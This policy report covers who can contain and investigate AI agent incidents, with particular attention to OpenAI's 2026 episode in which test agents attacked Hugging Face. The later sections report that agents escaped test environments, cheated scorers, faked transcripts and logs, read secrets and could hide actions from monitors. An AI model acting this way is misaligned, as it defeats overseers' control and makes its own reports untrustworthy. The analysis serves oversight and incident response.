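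The EU divides the work by subject. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can restrict one across the EU market. National authorities supervise high-risk systems, national cyber teams help the victims, and each country runs its own police and civil protection. A network of national cyber agencies coordinates the response to large attacks. If an AI agent disrupted power companies in four countries, the AI Office could deal with the developer but could not direct any electricity engineers. European governments defend this division because the EU treaties leave national security to them.

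### Can a task force command a response?

Hindustan Times reports that Democratic Representative Lori Trahan told CNN the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and that Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or serve as public relations. When Trump announced the Force, he did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Without a statute, the Force cannot require a company to hand over logs, stop a test or respond to its calls. It cannot direct a governor, and it has no emergency fund of its own.

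Its defenders could reply that PPD-41 is not a statute either, yet the coordination groups formed under it got the agencies working together within days of SolarWinds. The president doesn't need Congress's permission to tell his departments who leads. Members of the Force also bring powers from their other jobs. For instance, Ferguson's commission can demand documents from companies.

That reply holds for federal agencies. PPD-41 could rely on existing laws, since the FBI had warrants and Congress had given Homeland Security the job of helping victims. No law gives a federal agency the equivalent job of overseeing a frontier developer in an emergency, so the Force would be coordinating powers that mostly don't exist. This might never matter if the company cooperates.

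In 2020, the White House's coronavirus task force could bring officials together and speak for the president, but within two months FEMA had to take over much of the operation because it had the regional offices, supply contracts and disaster money. Governors still bid against each other for ventilators. No agency has comparable resources for an AI emergency. CISA comes closest, but its legal authority concerns cybersecurity. CAISI has the experts but lacks the operational staff.

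Trahan's point about durability is less certain. A later president could dissolve the Force with a signature, but the same was true of PPD-41, which outlasted three changes of party in the White House. It probably survived because agencies had trained on it and nobody had a better arrangement. The Force has until February to recommend an arrangement that agencies, governors and companies could practise in the same way. It can do that without a new law, but only Congress can give an agency the power to make an unwilling developer take part.

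## Containing the incident: powers and measures

The developer's own engineers can usually stop an AI agent fastest, because they control the computers it runs on. A government may have the legal authority to stop the agent but no technical means of doing so, and in the United States it often lacks the authority too. Planners need to know which measures would stop an incident and who has the authority to order them if a company refuses.

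### The ten voluntary practices

The US government's most detailed account of the measures is the ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. The table draws on summaries by National Law Review and The Vanguard USA.

| Stage | Practice | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give each agent only the access its task needs, use disposable machines, and let traffic out only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway |
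| Prepare | 2. Staff readiness | Score severity, hold drills, bring in independent auditors, and assess the risks before starting a run |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Write down each agent's limits, watch its reasoning, outputs and network traffic, and plant decoys ("canaries") that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and test whether they can fool them |
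| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep model weights, test environments and tamper-resistant logs, and check similar agents for the same failure |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, cancel any credentials they reached, and close hidden ways back in |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restart | Rebuild from verified copies, and confirm that the monitors and shutdown controls work and would have caught the incident |
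| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agent got into, even if they were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA |
| Report | 10. The public | Share details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

Several of these measures address failures in OpenAI's July incident. For instance, the agents had read credentials for the monitoring tool, and a systematic check of similar agents might have found the model version that OpenAI overlooked.

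An incident during training raises a further problem because the model is still learning. If engineers penalise only the breakouts that a monitor catches, the model may learn to avoid the monitor instead of staying within its limits. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning repairs that neither reward the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect. They don't seem to have explained how to do this, and it may be the hardest item on the list.

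The practices are voluntary and meant mainly for developers, though the agencies say they may also suit companies that deploy highly capable agents. Businesses that only adopt AI agents have separate guidance, which CISA (2026) published in May with partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. National Law Review expects courts and insurers to treat the October practices as a benchmark for reasonable care. If so, a developer that ignores them could be held liable in a lawsuit, but no official can make it follow them during an incident.

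A contributor to TechRadar from Mitiga points out that the monitoring practice covers the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. Companies following the shutdown practice would cancel the credentials an agent had reached, but can only cancel those they know about.

### Where the off switch stops working

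In the newspaper article *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer says that switching off an AI agent in a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy", for example by cutting the power. But stopping an AI system worldwide might mean shutting down the internet.

Most incidents will fall between those two cases. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Suppose an agent runs in the cloud and can use a company's email, calendar and bank account. If responders disconnect the laptop where it started, it can still make payments. Cancelling its permissions would cut off its access to all three services. The workshop report lists this kind of containment among the areas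 that need more work.

Cutting off the model may not be enough either. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says in the same newspaper article that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", the small program that gives the model its memory and tools. If one company cuts the connection, the harness can switch to another company's model, or to a Chinese one. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee success.

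Responders probably cannot guarantee containment, but they rarely need to. Most agent harnesses that use a commercial model need an account with its provider, so a few large providers could stop many agents by refusing the same customer on the same afternoon. The providers would need an agreed way to identify that customer to one another. This would not work against an agent running an open model on its owner's machine.

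Somani and colleagues similarly concluded in a 2025 RAND report that ordinary defences such as firewalls and malware detection are essential but may be insufficient, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend that developers prepare rapid, flexible measures and that researchers do more work on containment methods. If they are right about resources, detecting an incident an hour sooner may help more than a stronger off switch, because the system would have fewer footholds to remove.

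### Matching measures to severity

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes three classes of containment and distinguishes accidents from cases where an AI system deliberately resists human control.

| Class | Scale of the measures | Accident | AI system that resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, human approval for each step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
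| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power, a coordinated international response |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and industrial production |

For accidents he recommends circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, which act automatically and reset quickly. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. A circuit breaker for AI should fail safe, so that the system disconnects if somebody or something disables the breaker.

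He recommends escalating against a system that resists. Officials would authorise each step at a progressively higher level and keep it in place until they had verified that it worked. He reserves class 2 for an imminent loss of human control over society, because shutting down power could itself harm billions of people.

Responders may not be able to tell which kind of incident they are facing, as Gruetzemacher partly concedes. OpenAI's agents hid messages and faked logs, which looks like resistance, but they were apparently trying to pass a test. It seems sensible to start with circuit breakers in either case, since using them unnecessarily does little harm, and to escalate if the system works around them.

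The framework covers only incidents where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which excludes nearly every incident in 2026. But its example of a class 0 incident comes close to the Hugging Face attack. In it, a rogue agent in a data centre writes malware that exploits unknown software flaws, and the developer detects and stops it. The example was published in May, two months before the attack.

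Gruetzemacher also suggests moving up a class once the incident's damage roughly matches the damage the stronger measures would cause. Taken literally, this would make officials wait until the incident had already done that much harm. The rule works better if they count the harm they expect from waiting.

Once the system has been stopped, he proposes removing the danger before lifting the restrictions, because a hidden copy could start again as soon as the network came back. He calls this second step threat neutralisation, and suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" until engineers have checked them. This step could take much longer than the shutdown, and the restrictions would do more damage the longer they lasted.

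### What officials in Europe, California and China can order

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it can request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request.

The Commission must evaluate a model and find serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk before it can demand measures to reduce that risk. To restrict or withdraw a model, it only has to consider the step "necessary and appropriate". In an emergency, it could therefore restrict or withdraw a model sooner than it could demand milder measures. It would probably still want an evaluation first, since the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

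Withdrawing a model from the EU market doesn't stop the developer from running it elsewhere, and a recall can't retrieve an open model that people have downloaded. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. Even with its new powers, the Commission probably could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its July tests.

California's powers are less specific, and SB 53 does not let any official stop a model. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction under the state's general law on unfair business practices.

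The governor's emergency powers go further. Newsom used them in March 2020 to close much of the state's economy because of Covid-19, so he could plausibly order a developer in San Francisco to suspend a test. But the law requires a disaster or extreme peril to people and property within the state. If the agent were attacking only a water company in Ohio, a court might well find that the governor could not declare an emergency.

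China's authorities have the broadest containment powers. Under the Cybersecurity Law, they can restrict network communications in a region during a major security emergency if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. Before that law existed, they cut most of Xinjiang's internet access for about ten months after riots there in July 2009. The 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious.

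Like the EU rules, China's AI rules do not apply to models that a company keeps from the public. This gap may matter less in China, where companies have strong reasons to follow an informal request. In June 2025 several popular Chinese chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs during the national university entrance exams, to prevent cheating. Chinese companies could presumably switch off other features as quickly if officials wanted them to.

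### American emergency laws

No federal statute clearly allows an official to order a frontier developer to shut down a model. Three older emergency laws come closest, but all fit poorly.

- Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, which an American company's own agent would not.
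- Under section 706 of the Communications Act, the president can close facilities for wire communication during a war or a threat of war. Congress wrote it for telephones and telegraphs, and lawyers dispute whether it covers the internet. It would in any case cut the network and leave the model running.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies put government orders first and can allocate scarce materials. President Biden used its information-gathering powers in 2023 to make developers report large training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The government might try to reassign a developer's chips, but Congress wrote the act to get things made, and a court could easily reject using it to stop something.

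The courts have restrained presidents who stretched such powers. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

Judges can also help by authorizing the removal of malicious code. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete hackers' code from hundreds of private computers running Microsoft's email software, without asking the owners first. A similar warrant might let the FBI remove software that an AI agent had left on its victims' machines. Such a warrant would be less useful against the developer, since deleting the code does not stop the agent from coming back.

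### The kill-switch bills

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

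Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill covering any AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator offering it to others at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year.

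The bill would probably not have covered the attack that came just before it. A covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. The main model was also an internal one that OpenAI did not sell. Unless the department counted revenue from earlier versions, the revenue test could also exempt the newest and least understood models for months, because a model released this month earned nothing last year.

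The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has a wider reach and a higher threshold. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development, possibly including internal tests, over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for refusing. A breach like Hugging Face's, which exposed code and credentials, would hardly count as catastrophic, so the secretary might have had to wait for something much worse before acting. As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. In November, Trahan outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

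Senator John Kennedy wanted to pass a milder bill that would make AI companies build their own kill switches, but met opposition from both parties, according to The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’*. The bill was apparently the AI Emergency Button Act, which the Senate declined to fast-track on 16 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later.

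Lieu wants his bill to pass before this Congress ends, but it was still in committee in late November. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. The two main House bills support his argument, since they would give the power to different departments under different tests.

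### What it costs to stop, and to wait

A shutdown order disrupts the work of people who use the system. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for four weeks. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass the block rose. ChatGPT was four months old at the time, and a shutdown today would affect many more businesses. A security executive quoted by ITPro says that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single model.

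A long delay can cost even more. In this invented case, ten organisations report break-ins, and the number doubles every six hours. Officials suspect the agents in a popular office assistant, but human hackers might be responsible. Each break-in costs $1 million to clean up. Switching off the whole assistant costs its users $100 million a day. Switching off only its agent features costs $10 million a day and would stop the break-ins just as well.

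If officials wait a day for better evidence, another 150 organisations will suffer break-ins, at a cost of $150 million. If the assistant is responsible, officials will have to switch it off anyway, so waiting gains nothing. If it is not, switching it off wastes $100 million. They should therefore switch the assistant off now if the probability that it is responsible, *p*, satisfies 150*p* > 100(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 40%. During the second day, 2,400 more organisations would suffer break-ins.

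| What officials switch off | Certainty needed on day 1 | Certainty needed on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole assistant | 40% | 4% |
| Agent features only | 6% | 0.4% |

The numbers are invented, but two lessons should hold for any incident that spreads this way. The certainty officials need to justify a shutdown drops quickly as the harm grows, so requiring proof before any shutdown is a bad rule. A partial shutdown also needs much weaker evidence than a full one. Developers should therefore build separate switches for separate functions, and legislators should let officials order partial measures.

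Good records make it possible to suspend only part of a system. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend the whole system unnecessarily. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if society can cope with it, and recommends reserves of food and backup power for the worst cases. For an AI office assistant, much cheaper preparations would be enough, such as requiring hospitals and utilities to practise working without it for a day.

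Money is a poor measure when lives depend on the service. If doctors use a model to read scans, an order should exempt them or give them time to switch to another system, much as power companies spare hospitals when they have to cut power to parts of a city.

### OpenAI's pauses and the restart

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026 without a government order. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company slowed its training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. According to Axios, that pause covered one kind of training for two weeks. OpenAI later said it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

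The second pause began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, with internet access barred.

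This is good evidence that a pause can be useful, because fixing the configuration error alone would have left those other routes open. After the hasty restart in July, by contrast, the agents were soon back on the internet. Testing containment with agents that are good at escaping is also risky, and the October practices advise companies to do it only where a stray agent could not harm critical systems.

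The pauses are weaker evidence that companies will contain incidents voluntarily when doing so would seriously hurt their business. The pauses delayed OpenAI's own research but apparently left its customers' services running. A company deciding whether to switch off a product that millions of people pay for would face much more pressure to wait.

OpenAI also judged for itself when it was safe to resume training. It disclosed the restart only on 23 October, 22 days afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review that year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified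 the fixes.

Under the October practices, senior leaders should let a run resume only if they are satisfied with the risk, but they also lose most from a delay. A stricter rule would let a company restart only after an independent evaluator had repeated the escape attempts and confirmed that they failed. The evaluator would need a deadline, perhaps a week, because a company that expected an indefinite wait would have good reason not to pause.

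## Exercises and investigations after an incident

OpenAI found weaknesses in its research environments by having agents attack them. A government can look for weaknesses in its emergency plan by rehearsing it, and a real incident will show what the rehearsals missed.

### CISA's two exercises

In June 2024 CISA held the first federal exercise with private companies on AI security incidents, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 specialists took part in the four-hour tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an invented emergency. CISA named 13 companies that took part, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, and five government participants, including the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department.

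The first exercise simulated a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system, and participants worked out what to tell one another and when. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted a second exercise that September. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second exercise included companies that use AI in critical infrastructure and tested a draft of the playbook that CISA published the following January.

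CISA has said that the exercises helped refine the playbook, but it does not seem to have listed what it changed. It did change the title from the planned "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" to "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook". The new title fits a document that also covers weaknesses nobody has exploited yet.

Neither exercise appears to have rehearsed a control incident. The companies practised the role of victims receiving government help. Two years later, the attackers were agents from OpenAI, which had taken part in the first exercise.

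### Exercises since 2024

RAND ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials among the players. In the scenario, China stirs up anger in the United States about AI and jobs, then moves to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to act. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the trouble first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The games are good at revealing such gaps, but they can't show how quickly real offices would respond.

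In July 2026, members of the House of Representatives practised responding to Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure in a simulated crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The report was published the day after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but in this exercise too the enemy was a foreign state.

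The companies have rehearsed something closer to the July attack. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) first reported that executives at leading developers were preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophe. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, the scenarios include a rogue AI that disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. A government that joined one of these sessions would learn whom to call and what that person can switch off.

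An exercise also needs a measurable purpose. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley relays advice to decide beforehand how to judge success, such as by response time or whether a warning reached the right people, and to add obstacles such as failing tools. A security researcher he interviewed says teams without a clear aim end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons".

Some of the most useful tests need no scenario. Services Australia could send itself a realistic incident notice at 2.42 a.m., when OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach arrived, and time how long the National Cyber Security Coordinator takes to hear of it. In September 2026 that took nine days. At 4 a.m. on a Sunday, a developer could try to reach an official with authority to convene experts, and the official could try to reach an engineer who can stop a test.

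### How 24 countries compare

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) compares 24 countries on 22 indicators. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and many Chinese technology companies contributed to the work. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, the EU panel's nominee for chair.

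One indicator covers the response to incidents. Researchers looked for public evidence of six things: an emergency plan that covers AI, coordination between agencies, an exercise with an AI scenario, a response to an actual AI incident, a review afterwards, and a record of recovery or of checks that the fixes worked. They marked each one yes or no, and the combination determines the tier.

| Tier | Plan covering AI | What else the country needs |
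|---|---|---|
| S (highest) | Yes | A review afterwards; coordination or a recovery record; an exercise or a real response |
| A | Yes | Any one of coordination, review or recovery record; an exercise or a real response |
| B | Yes | Any one of coordination, an exercise or a real response |
| C | Not required | Any one of a plan, an exercise or a real response |
| D | No | – |

About 40% of the countries reached S or A, which the researchers call "relatively stable arrangements". Their other totals imply that this was ten countries. By the same standard, 16 countries could monitor AI risks, so more governments were prepared to notice a problem than to deal with one. Seven had arrangements for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders, and six had a working system for reporting incidents and near misses.

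The researchers charted the 24 countries' results on the 22 indicators but did not combine them into an overall score or ranking. They caution that finding no evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that a country lacks it.

The scoring rule gives more weight to written plans than to exercises. A country with a plan, a coordination rule and a single exercise since January 2024 gets an A, however short the exercise was, so CISA's four-hour exercise in Reston would be enough. A country that drills every month but has never written a plan gets a C. Even for an S, a response to a real incident can replace an exercise, whether or not the response went well. The cut-off date was 31 August 2026, so the ten October practices and Australia's review of the Medicare breach came too late to count.

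### Investigating a plane crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines and may itself have made mistakes.

The board invites the airline, the manufacturers and the unions to join as "parties". The parties supply engineers who know the aircraft, help collect facts and can propose conclusions, but lawyers and insurers may not take part. The board's staff then write the analysis without the parties, and the members vote on a "probable cause" and on recommendations. The Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it but doesn't have to follow them.

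The US National Transportation Safety Board does not decide who is legally liable, and the law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. It can still name a company whose failures led to an accident. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 over Oregon. The board published the basic facts a month later, including signs that four bolts were missing. In June 2025 it found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and supervise its factory workers.

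The same investigation also shows how evidence gets lost. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time. Boeing could not produce a record of who had removed the panel at the factory. In June 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to investigation information after an executive discussed unpublished details with reporters. Boeing remained a party while the investigation continued without its access. This is a useful precedent for dealing with an AI developer that tries to shape the public account of an incident.

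### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered a similar board for cyberattacks in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its members were senior officials and security experts from companies, who all kept their normal jobs. The board had no power to compel evidence. It published three reports, on a flaw in the widely used Log4j software (2022), the Lapsus$ hacking group (2023) and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service (2024).

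The Microsoft report is the best argument for the model. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers got a crucial signing key, and corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked it to. Despite Microsoft's cooperation, the board never established how the hackers got the key.

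In January 2025, on the first day of the new administration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies at the time and never finished. It does not appear to have published anything since, and it is unclear whether it has any members.

Congress created the NTSB by statute, so a department can't dismiss its members by letter. That protection has limits, as President Trump removed the vice chairman in May 2025, before the vice chairman's term ended. But the board kept working, and its investigators are permanent staff. An AI board would need at least the same statutory basis and permanent investigators.

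### Six days at OpenAI

The closest thing to an accident investigation of an AI system so far is the study of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI commissioned the study and published its own technical report the same day. At OpenAI's request, the security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings for the company's report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked in OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their report came out on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's announcement, which is about as fast as the NTSB's preliminary reports.

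People had believed that one or two agents were involved in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number at about 700. They were among some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, but that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board of their own. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the hacking test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

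The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI said the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the scorer worked. The remedy depends on the motive, because a developer can store answers somewhere else if agents steal them, but agents that set out to fool the scorer may do so in any test that has one.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 7% of the transcripts examined were fakes. At that rate, an investigator who picks ten transcripts at random has a 52% chance of reading at least one fake. An investigation that relied on what the agents wrote about themselves would therefore quickly go wrong.

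The investigation had considerable limits. OpenAI chose the main period, 7 to 13 July. The investigators also looked back as far as 26 June, but neither period covered the warning in late May or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Their job was to examine the agents' behaviour, not to establish why staff had let the test continue after the June alert. To read every message in six days, the three investigators would each have had to read almost 3,900 a day, so they must have relied on samples or software.

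A study of that length also could not trace the behaviour back to the model's training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations to do this. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR estimates that this would take weeks or months, with a narrower first report to give the public basic facts. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) states that the company had deactivated and encrypted the main model by 28 July. That was right for containment, but nobody can now rerun the test unless the company restores the model.

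Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cuts they mark. But a reader commenting on the forum copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the access terms extremely restrictive and asked for "NTSB-level access". The reader is right that OpenAI could have refused access, whatever one thinks of its terms.

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | METR and Redwood |
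|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Act of Congress | Executive order | Agreement with OpenAI |
| Who chose the case | The law and the board | The government and the board | OpenAI |
| Evidence | Subpoenas | Voluntary | Whatever OpenAI agreed to show |
| Time | About 30 days for basic facts, 1–2 years for the cause | About 8 months for Microsoft | 36 days after the announcement |
| Duty to answer recommendations | The Transportation Department, in 90 days | None | None |

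### GovAI's proposals and the objections

GovAI wants governments to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU's rules do not require one, nor do they make developers routinely share what they learn. Four of GovAI's other recommendations would make investigations work better:

- Developers would have to preserve specified data, which would prevent the AI equivalent of an overwritten voice recorder.
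- They would need more reliable ways to attribute an agent to its owner, which would have helped Hugging Face in July.
- Regulators would pilot safe harbours, meaning some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
- Developers would have to write plans to fix what failed, and someone would check that they had carried them out and shared the lessons with the industry.

Somebody must decide what "sufficiently serious" means. If the threshold were a final grade of 3 on the illustrative five-level scale, the Hugging Face attack would qualify and the Medicare breach, at 2, would not. Yet investigators could learn more about slow reporting from the Medicare case. A second trigger could cover any case in which the victim learned of the incident more than 30 days after it happened.

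Cost is the weakest objection. Five investigators earning $250,000 a year would cost about $310,000 for three months. Computing and the company's own engineers' time would add to that, but a developer that counts as large under the state laws earns more than $500 million a year. METR worked on the July case without payment, according to noze, but relying on goodwill is not a long-term alternative. Finding enough investigators is the harder problem, because the same few experts would be in demand for assessment councils, and those who advised during an incident shouldn't judge the response to it.

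A stronger objection is that a full account of how agents escaped could help the next attacker or reveal training methods, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Aviation investigators also see trade secrets, and they publish only what they need to explain the cause. The July arrangement let OpenAI cut text and let the investigators say whether the cuts mattered. It would be safer if the investigators made the cuts and the company could only object, because a developer would be tempted to call an embarrassing fact a secret.

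Legal exposure is the hardest problem for investigations. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a security firm's report on its 2019 data breach. Since then companies have had good reason to keep written findings short or to run investigations through their lawyers. Congress could bar the use of an AI board's reports in damages suits, as it does with aviation accident reports. Victims would lose the convenience of the reports but could still use the underlying logs and question the engineers. The rule would not stop prosecutors from using the reports in criminal cases.

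### When to declare an incident over

AI officials can stand down an emergency before investigators have finished, provided that they know what to check. After the Alaska Airlines accident, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft within a day. It approved an inspection procedure 18 days later, and airlines returned each plane to service once it had passed, about 17 months before the NTSB determined the probable cause. The FAA could allow this because it knew which part to check on every plane.

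Six checks seem necessary. No government has adopted them as a rule, but each answers a failure in the 2026 cases.

| Check | Evidence that settles it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy has stopped | The number of copies started matches the number stopped, on records the agents could not edit | OpenAI found an overlooked model version four days after stopping the main one |
| No access remains | Each owner confirms replacing every password or key the agents could have read | Agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's systems |
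| Every victim knows | A named person at each organisation has replied | OpenAI's email to Australia went unread for more than a day |
| The way out is closed | Outsiders repeat the escape and fail | Agents got back on the internet as soon as tests resumed in July |
| The evidence is safe | Somebody outside the company holds a copy | Agents faked some of their own transcripts |
| Unfinished work has an owner | A list gives a name and a date for each repair | In October nobody outside OpenAI had verified its latest fixes |

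Officials should then wait through a quiet period. The World Health Organization declares an Ebola outbreak over 42 days after the last patient has tested negative or been buried, twice the virus's longest incubation period. An AI agent has no incubation period, but its logs may show how long it tends to go between actions. If the longest gap was nine days, doubling it gives a quiet period of 18 days. A hidden copy could wait longer, so officials should use the quiet period to support a search, not replace it.

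An official outside the company should declare the incident over, after the expert council has stated how confident it is that nothing is still running. The declaration should also say what would reopen the case. Liberia was first declared free of Ebola on 9 May 2015, and a new case appeared 51 days later. After an AI incident, any new use of a stolen login or any contact from an address the agent had used should restart the response automatically.
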